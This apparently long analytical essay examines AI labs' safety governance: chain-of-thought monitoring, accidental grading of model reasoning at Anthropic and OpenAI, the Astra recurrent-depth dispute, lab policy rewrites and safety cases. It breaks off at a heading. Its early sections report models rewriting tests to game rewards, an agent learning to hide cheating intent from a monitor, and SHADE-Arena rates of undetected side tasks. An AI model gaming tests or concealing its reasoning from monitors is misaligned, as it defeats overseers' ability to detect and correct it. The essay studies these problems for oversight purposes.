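Labs train reasoning models largely by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a grader (a program or another AI model) scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. In a hypothetical example, a model earns one point for making a piece of software pass its tests. An honest attempt succeeds 40% of the time, so it earns 0.4 points on average. Cheating, for instance by rewriting the tests, earns the full point unless the grader notices.

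| What the model does | Average score if the grader sees only the result | Average score if the grader also sees the reasoning and gives nothing for admitted cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Tries honestly | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Cheats and writes that it is cheating | 1 | 0 |
| Cheats without writing so | 1 | 1 |

A grader that scores only the result rewards cheating, but the model gains nothing by leaving the cheating out of its reasoning. Staff who find a remark there about rewriting the tests can fix the task. If the grader also scores the reasoning, the highest score goes to a model that cheats and writes acceptable reasoning, and staff lose that warning. Penalising bad reasoning can still do some good, because a model that never happens to try hidden cheating may settle on honesty. But staff can no longer easily tell whether the model is honest or hiding its cheating.

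Models also write out their reasoning because they sometimes have to. Nearly all leading models are transformers, which pass information up through a fixed number of layers to produce each token (a word or part of a word). A transformer can get a result from its later layers back to its earlier ones only by writing it down and reading it again. Korbak and colleagues conclude that a long enough chain of reasoning must therefore pass through the text. On easier tasks, models tend to write out their reasoning even though they don't need to. Grading probably weakens that tendency more than it weakens the need, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (CoT is short for chain of thought).

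### From an internal worry to public advice

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, had been urging work on faithful reasoning since the second half of 2023. Reasoning is faithful if it accurately reflects how a model reaches its answer. He later got permission to publish a list of internal documents, including two with his research ideas on the subject. He recalls that by 2023 people inside OpenAI were speculating that training away a model's bad thoughts would teach it to disguise them.

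OpenAI made a similar argument publicly in September 2024, when it announced o1, its first reasoning model. It hoped to monitor the chain of thought for signs that a model was manipulating users. It wrote that this would work only if the model could express its thoughts unaltered, so OpenAI could not train the chain of thought to follow company policy or please users.

In March 2025 OpenAI published the results of an experiment in which researchers told an AI agent to make partly finished software pass all its tests, while a second model monitored the agent's reasoning and actions. OpenAI reported that the monitor was very good at flagging attempts to subvert the tests, and that during training the agent had discovered two ways of cheating that affected nearly all the tasks. When the researchers penalised the agent for thinking about cheating, its performance improved at first, but some misbehaviour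 remained and the agent could learn to hide its intent. OpenAI therefore advised developers against "applying strong optimization pressure directly" to the reasoning of leading models, in a passage that thezvi quotes in *The Most Forbidden Technique*. It hoped that later research would find a safe way to do so.

The paper by Korbak and colleagues followed in July. Its roughly forty authors included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and several researchers at Anthropic. They asked developers to measure how monitorable their models were, publish the results in system cards and consider them when deciding whether to train or release a model. They did not ask for a ban on grading the models' reasoning. In their view, a lab might justifiably accept slightly less monitorable reasoning if supervising it made a model much better aligned, and firm commitments could get in the way of better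 safety methods.

The labs had therefore agreed to the rule only in a loose sense. Researchers from rival labs agreed on the danger, but they wrote as individuals, and the paper committed no company to anything. The risk analysis was still unusually complete. The claim and the reasons for it were public, and OpenAI had even said that its advice should be revisited if a safer method was discovered. Neither the paper nor OpenAI's advice explained how a company should ensure that every task in a large training run followed the advice.

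### Anthropic's three lapses

Anthropic's earliest known lapse came from unclear priorities. In a pilot risk report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) wrote that its training had probably discouraged Opus 4 and an earlier model, Sonnet 3.7, from revealing harmful information in their reasoning. The company had no strict policy against this, and it admitted to "internal miscommunications" on the subject, which became clear only when METR asked about it. If some staff thought the company was leaving the reasoning alone while others were putting pressure on it in training, the company failed to pass on a warning.

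Anthropic moved away from training on the chain of thought in its next models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. On 5 December 2025, Anthropic (2025) added a paragraph to the Opus 4.5 system card clarifying that it had continued to avoid this training.

Two technical errors then affected the next Opus model, Opus 4.6. The smaller one exposed the reasoning to graders in fewer than 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of training, and Anthropic reported it in the model's system card. The larger one went unnoticed for longer. In its April 2026 risk update on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic disclosed that graders had been able to see the reasoning in about 8% of that model's training episodes (single attempts at a task). The affected tasks involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and maths problems. The same error had affected Opus 4.6 and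 Sonnet 4.6.

A grader can see the reasoning without penalising it. For example, a program that checks whether a spreadsheet has the right total will probably ignore any reasoning it receives. But some of the graders were preference models, which score answers by how much people are likely to prefer them, and these could easily give higher marks to reasoning that reads well.

When Anthropic discovered the smaller error in Opus 4.6, the larger error had already affected the same model. Redwood Research argues that Anthropic should have reworked its process then to prevent any further exposure. A wider search might have protected Mythos Preview, unless its training was already too far along. But Anthropic may have searched more widely and still missed the larger error.

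### OpenAI finds the same mistake

In its first assessment, published after the Mythos disclosure, Redwood Research praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning free of such training pressure. In May 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had made the same kind of mistake. It had built an automatic system to detect graded reasoning, used it to check past training runs, and found that some graders had received the chain of thought.

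OpenAI showed its draft to Redwood Research before publication and changed it in response to criticism. Redwood's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* notes that the affected grader scored 1.5% of episodes for GPT-5.4 Thinking. According to *OpenAI Just Admitted a Safety Process Went Wrong During Training*, the error also affected several of OpenAI's Instant and mini models but not the newer GPT-5.5.

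| Lapse | Models | Known extent | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's unclear priorities | Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4 | Anthropic gave further details only to METR | METR asked questions |
| Anthropic's smaller error | Opus 4.6 | Under 0.01% of samples | Anthropic noticed it and reported it in the system card |
| Anthropic's larger error | Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Mythos Preview | About 8% of episodes for Mythos Preview | Anthropic disclosed it in its April 2026 risk update |
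| OpenAI's accidental grading | GPT-5.4 Thinking and several Instant and mini models | 1.5% of episodes for GPT-5.4 Thinking | OpenAI's automatic system scanned past training runs |

None of the three technical errors was forgetting in the usual sense. Both companies had published their reasons or their practice, and nothing suggests that anyone decided to depart from them. The retrieval test assumes that somebody made a decision, so it is little help with a rule that staff remember but fail to carry out.

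### A rule that nobody enforces

In what it calls wild speculation, Redwood Research suggests that many groups at Anthropic were probably building training environments (tasks with their graders) at the same time. Any of them could have exposed the reasoning by mistake, and in this account nobody was directly responsible for preventing this.

If that is right, the rule would have become less reliable as the company grew, even if everyone remembered it. Suppose that whoever builds an environment has a 99% chance of following the rule. With ten environments, the chance that at least one breaks it is

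1 − 0.99^10 ≈ 10%

If each of 200 environments has an independent 1% chance of breaking the rule, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%. These figures are invented, but they show how a lab can break a written rule even when almost everyone follows it. New staff who have never heard the reasons for the rule would make errors more likely. Redwood expects AI systems to do the same as they take over more of this work, because they tend to do well on things that somebody might check and to miss problems like this one.

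Anthropic checked its environments before training Mythos Preview. According to its risk update, the main check looked for ways to cheat and for mismatches between a task's instructions and its rewards, and a separate one looked for incentives to seek power. The main check found numerous problems, so staff could reasonably have assumed that it also covered whether graders could see the reasoning. But Anthropic does not describe either check as testing for that.

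### What a sample of 100 would have caught

Redwood suggests that a person could have found the larger error by examining 100 random samples of exactly what the graders received. If a fault affects a share f of episodes, and the reviewer recognises it every time, the chance that n random samples all miss it is

P(miss) = (1 − f)^n

The larger error appears in 8% of samples (f = 0.08), so a reviewer who reads 100 samples has a 0.92^100, or about 0.02%, chance of missing it. If we assume the smaller error appears in 0.01% of samples (f = 0.0001), the chance of missing it is 0.9999^100, or about 99%. To have a 95% chance of catching each error, the reviewer would need to read 36 samples for the larger and about 30,000 for the smaller.

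The first result depends on the reviewer knowing what to look for. A reviewer who had never heard that graders must not see the reasoning might not notice when they do. If the reviewer recognised the fault only one time in ten, a check of 100 samples would miss the larger error about 45% of the time. Reviewers therefore need to remember the rule too, and Redwood thinks miscommunication may still have been a problem at Anthropic.

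The reviewer also has to take samples from the right places. A reviewer who looked only at programming tasks would have missed the larger error, however many samples they took, because that error affected other kinds of work. For the smaller error, sampling mostly from the end of training would have helped. If all the exposed samples fell within the last hundredth of the run, they would make up 1% of that part, and a reviewer who took 100 samples from it would miss them all about 37% of the time.

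A program can do much of this without a reviewer. Redwood describes a test in which a program takes a finished episode, changes only the chain of thought, and has the grader score it again. If the score changes by more than the grader's normal random variation, the grader must be using the reasoning. A company could run this test on many episodes, including before an environment enters production. A grader that receives the reasoning but rarely responds to it could still pass, so it would be safer to also check what data each grader receives.

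Redwood estimates that one person could have noticed the larger error in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 in a few hours, and that a fairly reliable process for catching faulty environments would have taken a couple of person-weeks. Outsiders often underestimate such work, but even several times as much would be small next to the resources needed to train a leading model.

### Did the accidental grading do any harm?

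The evidence so far suggests that letting graders see the models' reasoning had little effect. OpenAI found no easily measurable difference between the scores given by graders that saw the reasoning and those given by graders that did not. Its monitorability score, which measures how useful the reasoning is for monitoring, also stayed fairly constant through the affected training. OpenAI reran the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and again found no effect on the monitorability score, but it did not do this for GPT-5.4 Thinking. In separate experiments, it deliberately applied training pressure to models' reasoning and did not see substantial changes in the properties it measured. All but one of these experiments had more affected samples than any of the released models had.

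Redwood mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis. It judged that this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern it would otherwise have had about releasing the affected models. It estimated perhaps a 3% chance that the training had taught the models to stop mentioning power-seeking goals, or something similarly worrying.

The remaining doubt concerns rare behaviour. Suppose that GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned such a goal in 0.1% of the episodes that the faulty grader scored, and that the grader marked it down only then. Those cases would make up

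1.5% × 0.1% = 0.0015%

of all episodes, or about one in 67,000. (Redwood's review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently through a slip.) The average scores would barely move. But if the run contained ten trillion tokens, which is Redwood's guess, about 150 million of them would belong to those episodes, and that might be enough to teach the model to leave the remark out. OpenAI staff told Redwood that they thought this unlikely but could not share their reasons.

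Redwood acknowledged that its verdict relied on trusting OpenAI. It found the evidence reasonable if the missing information was favourable, but "absolutely not convincing" to a reader who suspected OpenAI of selective reporting. OpenAI treats the scale of its training as a commercial secret, so outsiders can't work out the total pressure the model received.

Anthropic has published less about the effects of its errors. When Anthropic replaced Mythos Preview's reasoning on maths problems with a paraphrase, the model did just as well, so the original wording probably did not contain hidden information that helped it. On SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can carry out a side task undetected, Mythos Preview succeeded in about 3.8% of runs with long reasoning, compared with almost none for earlier models. It was more capable overall, which might explain the rise. Anthropic said it did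 not know whether the error had significantly affected the model's reasoning.

Anthropic also relied less on the chain of thought than OpenAI did. It wrote that monitoring a model's reasoning is not generally a reliable way to detect harmful intentions, and it based its claims about risk mainly on other evidence. Redwood therefore did not consider the three lapses typical of Anthropic's safety work. It worried mainly that similar mistakes would be far more dangerous with more capable models.

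Keeping graders from seeing a model's reasoning may not be enough to preserve it. Training a model to give pleasant answers can make its reasoning more pleasant too, because the same network produces both. Labs also train new models on text from older ones, and Anthropic traces this practice back to models that had some incentive to leave harmful content out of their reasoning. The effects of an old lapse may therefore persist in models whose own training followed the rule. Redwood thinks either mechanism could plausibly matter more than OpenAI's accident, and that campaigners and lab staff would be wrong to focus too heavily on this one rule.

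### The dispute over Astra

In March 2025 Kokotajlo welcomed OpenAI's advice and wondered how long it would last. He predicted that within a few years researchers would improve performance by finding ways for models to think without words, such as recurrence. Company leaders would then have to give up readable reasoning, fall behind their competitors or coordinate with them, and he doubted that they would coordinate.

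About eighteen months later, The Information reported that OpenAI had used a technique called recurrent depth in Astra, its forthcoming model. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future …*, explains that the technique sends the output of a block of layers back through that block several times before the model writes anything. A model with 60 layers normally performs 60 steps in sequence for each token. If it runs a block of 20 layers three more times, it performs 120 steps, and the added steps leave no text for a monitor to read. In some studies, such designs matched ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power.

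Accidental grading makes a model less likely to write down its reasoning. Recurrent depth is a different threat because it reduces the model's need to write anything down. Korbak and colleagues had warned about both in the same paper.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said that if the report was true, the company had apparently crossed one of the industry's few "redlines". Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, called the move "potentially reckless", noting that investigators had relied on the agents' chains of thought to work out what happened at Hugging Face. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research wrote that Astra seemed able to solve hard competition maths problems "entirely in its head", as TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) reported.

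Pachocki replied that OpenAI cared deeply about monitoring the chain of thought. He and colleagues said the company had limited the technique so that Astra's reasoning stayed legible. The original report had also called the use "limited", according to Gizmodo, and OpenAI had promised extra monitoring of Astra's reasoning. Pachocki expected monitoring to become harder for reasons unrelated to the architecture, and said he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting". He promised to share more details of the design later.

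OpenAI had not forgotten the warning, since Pachocki co-authored the 2025 paper with Greenblatt and Kokotajlo, and the company still calls monitorability an important part of its safety strategy. It is less clear whether OpenAI answered the earlier reasoning. Pachocki's reply partly does, because a model with a small amount of recurrence might still depend on text for any long chain of reasoning. If OpenAI tested this before choosing the design and found that monitoring still worked, the decision was a reasoned revision, or arguably no departure at all, but if it chose the design for efficiency without such evidence, it overruled the warning.

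The paper had suggested that a developer considering a less monitorable architecture should weigh the decision and then document it in the system card. It set no red line, so Adler's phrase overstates what the researchers had agreed. But in early September OpenAI had not yet published the details outsiders would need to judge the design. At Astra's launch, TNW had reported that the model's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's when the model tried to evade oversight. OpenAI describes this problem as an open research priority. The result doesn't show whether the architecture was the cause.

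Several critics worried more about the precedent than about Astra itself. Other companies might copy the technique and take it further, with each new model only slightly harder to read than the last, much as deviance became normal at NASA. Kokotajlo urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard with precise technical specifications, which would set a fixed level of monitorability for later designs.

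## When a lab's account of risk changes, is the earlier reasoning answered or dropped?

OpenAI's critics could judge Astra's design against a warning that the company's chief scientist had signed. Earlier reasoning is harder to use once a lab has rewritten the document that contained it, because people who read only the new version may not realise there was an argument to answer. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all rewritten prominent statements about risk since the start of 2025. One possible reason is that attention had moved on.

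### How attention fades

The economist Anthony Downs's 1972 essay *Up and Down with Ecology* described an "issue-attention cycle" in American public opinion. At first only experts know about a problem. Then an alarming event brings it to the public, who are briefly confident that somebody can solve it. Enthusiasm fades as people learn what a solution would cost and who would pay. Some get discouraged, others get bored, and a new issue takes over. The old problem then gets only occasional attention, although the agencies and programmes that governments created during the alarm usually survive.

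Downs offered no measurements. Candia and colleagues supplied some in *The universal decay of collective memory and attention* (2019), using citations to scientific papers and patents and online interest in songs, films and biographies. They found that attention falls quickly at first and then slowly. In their model, people begin by talking about something, and part of that memory passes into records before the talk dies away. The attention left after t years is

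S(t) = N / (p + r − q) × [(p − q)e^(−(p + r)t) + re^(−qt)]

N is the attention at the start, p is the rate at which talk fades, r is the rate at which talk passes into records, and q is the rate at which interest in the records fades. With invented yearly rates of 0.4 for p, 0.1 for r and 0.02 for q, attention falls to 25% of its starting level after five years but is still at 14% after twenty, when nearly all of it comes from the records. Candia and colleagues estimated that the fast early decline lasts five or six years for songs and twenty to thirty for biographies.

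We can't learn from either work why a company changed a policy. Unlike songs, safety policies have people who are paid to read them, and a company can keep worrying about a danger after newspapers stop covering it. The model is still a useful reminder that once people stop discussing a decision, later staff depend on what was written down.

A company can also say openly that public attention influenced its reasoning. When Anthropic rewrote its safety policy in 2026, it cited a political shift towards competitiveness and economic growth, which also changed the language governments use. Others can examine that reason, and it doesn't suggest that Anthropic had forgotten anything.

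### GPT-2 and iterative deployment

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several coherent paragraphs, but held back the full version because it feared that people would use such models "to generate deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale" (quoted in The Decoder). Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, writes that many academic researchers thought the fears overblown, and that some people suspected a publicity stunt. OpenAI later released a partial version, and the full model some months after that.

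Six years later, OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* gave a different account of the company's caution. It said OpenAI used to expect AGI to arrive in a sudden leap. Developers who expect a leap can only practise for it, by treating today's systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power", as OpenAI said it had done with GPT-2. The company now expected gradual progress, in which a developer makes the next system safe by learning from the current one. On this view, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

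Miles Brundage, who worked at OpenAI in 2019 and took part in the discussions about GPT-2, disputed this history. He said none of the caution had depended on expecting a sudden leap. OpenAI had released the model in stages and shared what it learned at each one, which he considered an early example of iterative deployment.

OpenAI still had access to its earlier reasoning, since its 2025 post mentions the concern about malicious use. But if Brundage is right, the post rejects a view about AGI that played no part in the decision. It does not examine whether the worry about misuse was reasonable in 2019. Other staff may have held that view about AGI, since a company's published reasons are not always its only ones. Even so, this is the kind of reinterpretation Foroughi and colleagues mean when they call organisational memory a social process. A new employee who read only the 2025 post would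 learn that OpenAI had once been too careful because of how it viewed AGI, when the caution may have been reasonable and the reason for it may have been misuse.

There is a good case for iterative deployment itself. OpenAI argues that releasing steadily better models gives society time to adapt and exposes dangers that nobody would have predicted from theory. In the same post, it wrote that the best time to act is before a risk fully materialises. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how OpenAI gave some staff a model trained for long tasks. The model failed in ways that existing tests had not covered, so OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests, added monitoring and then restored limited access. It concluded that the episode "reinforced the value of iterative deployment". Pausing was easier because the early users were OpenAI's own staff.

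Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a developer releases models often and changes little each time. Some of OpenAI's new systems might differ greatly from earlier ones. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, thezvi supports iterative deployment for now, but points out that critics in 2019 wanted OpenAI to publish the full model at once, when nobody knew what would happen. Not much happened, but OpenAI could have reversed a limited release if it had gone badly, and could not have recalled a model that anyone could download.

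Brundage worried most about the burden of proof, because he thought the 2025 post implied that people need overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before they can delay a release. NASA's managers had made the same demand of engineers who worried about O-rings and foam.

In 2023 OpenAI wrote that it would "operate as if these risks are existential" and would significantly change its plans for continuous deployment if the balance of benefits and harms shifted. The 2025 post keeps a milder version of this commitment, in which OpenAI might limit a risky model to trusted users or release only tools that the model had helped to make. Neither passage gives staff a way to tell when the balance has shifted.

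### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

When OpenAI (2023) introduced its Preparedness Framework for catastrophic risks, persuasion was one of the four categories it tracked, alongside cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats. The Decoder described the persuasion category as covering the risks of convincing people to change their beliefs or act on them. It also quoted Sam Altman, who expected AI to become superhumanly persuasive well before it became superhuman in general, and said this might lead to "some very strange outcomes".

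The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dropped persuasion. OpenAI now tracks a capability only if the danger meets five criteria:

- Someone can describe a plausible path from the capability to the harm.
- Tests can measure the capability.
- The harm would be severe, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
- People could not have caused the same harm with the tools of 2021.
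- The harm would be immediate, or nobody could feasibly put it right.

OpenAI wrote that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion", but did not say which of the five criteria they failed. The most likely are severity and immediacy, because propaganda usually works slowly and rarely causes thousands of deaths in an obvious way. OpenAI also argued that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. It said it would keep studying persuasion, investigate influence operations, and ban the use of its products for political campaigning, and that its Model Spec would continue to prohibit political manipulation.

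This is a sensible way to keep a framework for extreme risks from covering every possible harm. Fortune (2025) reported that Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe thought OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators. Steven Adler objected to another change, the end of required safety tests on fine-tuned models, but was glad overall that OpenAI had updated the framework.

OpenAI explained some of its other changes better. It said that it could not fully study nuclear weapons outside a classified setting, and that building them takes scarce material and equipment. It therefore put nuclear and radiological risks in a "research category" for dangers that don't meet the criteria but need more work. OpenAI did not give persuasion even that status, and did not explain why.

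OpenAI probably did not forget its earlier reasoning, since a spokesperson told Obsolete that Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, who had run the Preparedness team under the old framework, was closely involved in preparing the new one. The change is best described as a partly reasoned revision, because OpenAI stated a standard and a conclusion but not the reasoning that connected them. It also introduced the standard and removed the category in the same document, so outsiders had no chance to comment on the standard before OpenAI applied it.

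Later research has made the danger easier to measure. In December 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues published experiments in Science in which nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed political issues with 19 AI models. Training a model specifically to persuade increased its effect on people's opinions by as much as 51%, and the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. These results are a strong reason for OpenAI to reconsider if it dropped persuasion because nobody could measure it well, but they matter much less if it did so because the harm wasn't severe enough, since a change of opinion in an experiment is far less severe than thousands of deaths.

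OpenAI began releasing its flattering version of GPT-4o nine days after it published the new framework. Flattery and political persuasion are different problems, and the old framework might not have caught the update either. Still, OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, even though its Model Spec already discouraged it. A danger may get less attention when OpenAI moves it from a framework with required tests to a document without them, even if the company still cares about it.

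### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy defined AI Safety Levels, which required stricter safeguards for models with more dangerous abilities. Anthropic (2023) committed to pausing training or delaying releases "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply" with those safeguards. It also promised to manage its finances so it could afford to pause.

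Anthropic drew attention to this promise in its announcement, writing that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety work fell behind. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, which welcomed the British government's support for such policies, called the promise perhaps the policy's "most notable aspect". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the last version before the rewrite, still described a public commitment not to train or deploy catastrophically dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

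Version 3.0, in February 2026, ended the general promise. Anthropic now separates the safeguards it will adopt whatever its competitors do from stricter ones it recommends to the whole industry. It promises to delay a highly capable model for safety reasons in only two situations: when it has a clear lead over its competitors, and when it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors can show their own models are safe.

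The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), gives the main reason in its introduction. The danger to society depends on what every developer does, so if one stopped while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The developer that stopped would also lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

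A simple calculation shows what the argument depends on. Suppose five developers each have an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. The chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.98^5 ≈ 9.6%

If one developer stops and the others continue as before, the total risk falls to 7.8%. A pause makes the world more dangerous only if it raises the risk from each of the other four to more than about 2.5%. This could happen, for example, if they take the careful developer's customers and staff and have less reason to be cautious. These figures are invented, and Anthropic's introduction gives no estimate of the real effect.

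Anthropic (2026) also reported that the old policy had pushed staff to build better defences against people seeking help with chemical and biological weapons, and that other companies had adopted similar frameworks. Anthropic had hoped that a model crossing a danger threshold would persuade governments and rivals to act, but this mostly did not happen. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer show that the risk was low, but the tests were too weak to show that the risk was high. Some of the strictest safeguards might also be impossible for one company to put in place alone. Anthropic could have defined them loosely enough to meet, but thought that this would defeat the policy's purpose.

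In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post on the blog of the AI governance research group GovAI, Williams and Freund describe another problem with the old rules. Anthropic had an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it could force a pause. Williams and Freund first reacted rather negatively to the rewrite, but came to think that an honest account of the constraints was better than a promise Anthropic would not keep. They welcomed the new Risk Reports, published every three to six months, in which Anthropic must explain why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the dangers. They also noted that Anthropic still sets its own safety goals and judges its own progress.

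Others saw the change as a broken promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reported that many outsiders now expected Anthropic to make some effort on safety, but nothing that would interfere much with its business. A promise to pause is most useful when pausing is expensive, so critics can fairly object that Anthropic withdrew its promise before having to pause. Anthropic can reply that changing the policy during a crisis would have looked worse and left less time for debate.

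Anthropic answered most of its earlier reasoning, whether or not its new reasons are good enough. In 2023 it refused to use the danger from other companies' models to excuse danger from its own, because it wanted to avoid a "race to the bottom". In the 2026 introduction, it addresses the same concern but reaches a different conclusion. It also agreed to say when its models pose a significant risk in absolute terms, even if their contribution is small relative to that of competitors' models.

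However, Williams and Freund found that the new policy no longer covered nuclear and radiological risks or mentioned cyber operations, and didn't explain why. They guessed that Anthropic now thought these dangers unlikely to be catastrophic. The old policy's risk categories had included nuclear and radiological dangers. Its 2023 version had also named cyber threats as a possible source of catastrophic misuse, and required experts to test for them before Anthropic deployed a model at the next safety level. A later version listed cyber operations only as a capability under assessment. For all three risks, the answer to the second question of the retrieval test is "no".

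### Google's pledge on weapons

In June 2018 Google published a set of AI principles after thousands of employees protested against Project Maven, a contract to help the US military analyse drone footage. The principles listed applications that Google would not pursue, including weapons and other technologies whose main purpose was to injure people. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said the company would go on working with governments and the military in other areas.

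In February 2025, Google published new principles without that list. They commit the company to human oversight and to "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights". In a post explaining the update, James Manyika and Demis Hassabis wrote that AI had become a general-purpose technology, that countries were competing to lead in it, and that "democracies should lead in AI development". They wanted companies and governments that shared democratic values to work together, including on national security.

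A serious argument for removing the list is that international law allows countries to defend themselves, and a democracy whose best AI companies refuse to help may be weaker against a country whose companies have no choice. Margaret Mitchell, a former co-leader of Google's ethical AI team, told Bloomberg that the removal erased the work of people who had campaigned for the list, and that Google would probably now build technology that could kill people.

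The Maven protests had been front-page news, so Google's leaders could hardly have forgotten why the pledge existed. In their post, they argue for working on national security in general but don't discuss the pledge or explain why a ban on weapons had become a mistake. The closest description is that they overruled the pledge. But Google's list had contained almost no reasoning to answer. The employees had objected on moral grounds, writing that Google "should not be in the business of war", and new evidence about technology can't settle that kind of objection.

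### How a reason can disappear without a decision

Each of these changes was deliberate, but later staff may lose track of the old reasoning without anyone having decided that they should. New employees learn the current text, and few people have reason to open the superseded versions that contain the earlier reasoning. In a fast-growing company, few staff will remember the old position themselves.

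Anthropic (2026) makes old versions of its scaling policy unusually easy to find, keeping every one on a public page with a dated explanation of each change and marked-up comparisons for several of them. California now also requires large developers to justify material changes to their frameworks. But a newcomer who relied on the current policy's changelog could miss the most important change, which is that Anthropic dropped its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. The October 2024 entry mentions the commitment, but no later entry records its removal. In the entry for version 3.0, Anthropic calls the update a "comprehensive rewrite" and refers readers to the announcement, which doesn't contain the word "pause".

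A policy can also change a great deal through steps that each look modest. Anthropic allowed from the start that other developers' behaviour might justify weaker safeguards, and each major version of its policy widened the conditions under which it could.

| Version | When other developers' behaviour could justify weaker safeguards |
|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | In an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe, and after consulting governments |
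| 2.0 (October 2024) | If another developer had passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | In general: Anthropic promises the stricter safeguards only if it has a clear lead or its competitors have strong safeguards too |

A reader who compares version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy with version 2.0 sees a conditional promise become more openly conditional, but compared with version 1.0, the change is close to a reversal. In 2023 Anthropic wrote that it expected most updates to be "incremental", though it also called the policy an early iteration. The wider exception is not among the eleven notable changes that the changelog describes in version 2.0. NASA's engineers had a similar problem when they compared each damaged seal with the previous one instead of the original design.

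Wording can change with even less notice. thezvi quoted OpenAI's post about GPT-2 as describing "a level of caution disproportionate to their apparent power". On OpenAI's site the phrase is now "outsized caution", and the sentence also says that safety lessons come from such caution. It isn't clear which wording came first. The difference is small, but "disproportionate" sounds more like an admission of error, and a reader who sees only one version can't tell that there was another.

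Companies can also narrow the group that knows the full reasoning. Until July 2026, Anthropic promised to share unredacted Risk Reports with all staff who had regular clearance. It now promises to share them with at least 200 employees and to give the others with that clearance a version with minimal redactions. It explained that some information was too sensitive to circulate widely in a growing company. That is a reasonable precaution against leaks, but fewer people will be able to say later exactly why Anthropic judged a model safe enough.

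### Did the old arguments deserve to go?

Many early arguments about AI risk were wrong or too vague to use. For example, GPT-2 did not lead to the feared flood of convincing lies online. Anthropic's first policy would have required stricter safeguards for any model that showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive on its own, but a year later the company decided that those abilities did not call for those safeguards. The policy also required tests every three months, and the company found that this schedule left staff too little time to improve the tests. A company that kept every such rule would waste effort and might take its own policy less seriously.

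This is a good reason to change policies, but not to drop an argument without answering it, because an answer can be very short. Anthropic explained the change to its self-copying threshold in a few sentences. It had chosen the threshold while it was still working out the threat, and now thought the abilities in question were less dangerous. That explanation shows critics exactly what to dispute, and which judgement to revisit if a model turns out to copy itself more easily than expected. Anthropic left no comparable explanation for nuclear risks.

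Vague arguments are harder to answer, because a company can't refute a claim that nobody has stated clearly, but it can still record what the argument lacked. OpenAI has promised to review its tracked categories when it learns significant new information. If it had named the criterion that persuasion didn't meet, its staff would know which new findings should bring the category back.

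## Do safety cases preserve the reasoning behind a risk judgement?

Engineers in several dangerous industries use safety cases to record why they think something is safe and what would change their minds. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the safety case in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a safety-engineering critique of AI safety cases. The offshore oil industry followed after explosions and fire destroyed the Piper Alpha platform in 1988, killing 167 people. AI developers and the British government have since borrowed the idea.

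### What a safety case records

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) lists four parts of a safety case: the objectives a system must meet to be safe enough, arguments that it meets them, evidence that the arguments are true, and the scope within which the case holds. People who write safety cases usually split a broad claim into narrower ones until each is small enough to test. They also write down the assumptions that must stay true for the evidence to support the claim.

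A safety case for ICI's open-sided pump houses would have included measurements of leaks and airflow as evidence. It would also have put in writing the assumption that the sides would stay open, which an engineer who later wanted to add walls would have been contradicting.

A list of test results is much less useful to a newcomer. Someone who reads that an AI model failed 40 hacking tasks can't tell how much its developer relied on that result, or what would invalidate it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) points out that developers who use such tests to show that a model is safe are already implicitly arguing that it isn't capable enough to be dangerous. Safety researchers call this an inability argument.

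Safety cases were meant, from early on, partly to preserve reasons. Kelly (2011), in *Safety Cases*, said one motive for writing them was that the rationale behind prescriptive rules was often missing. The British Ministry of Defence (MOD) told its project teams that a safety case would keep important safety information recognisable and traceable even if they stored it in different places. The best-known safety case that failed to do either was for one of the ministry's own aircraft.

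### The Nimrod

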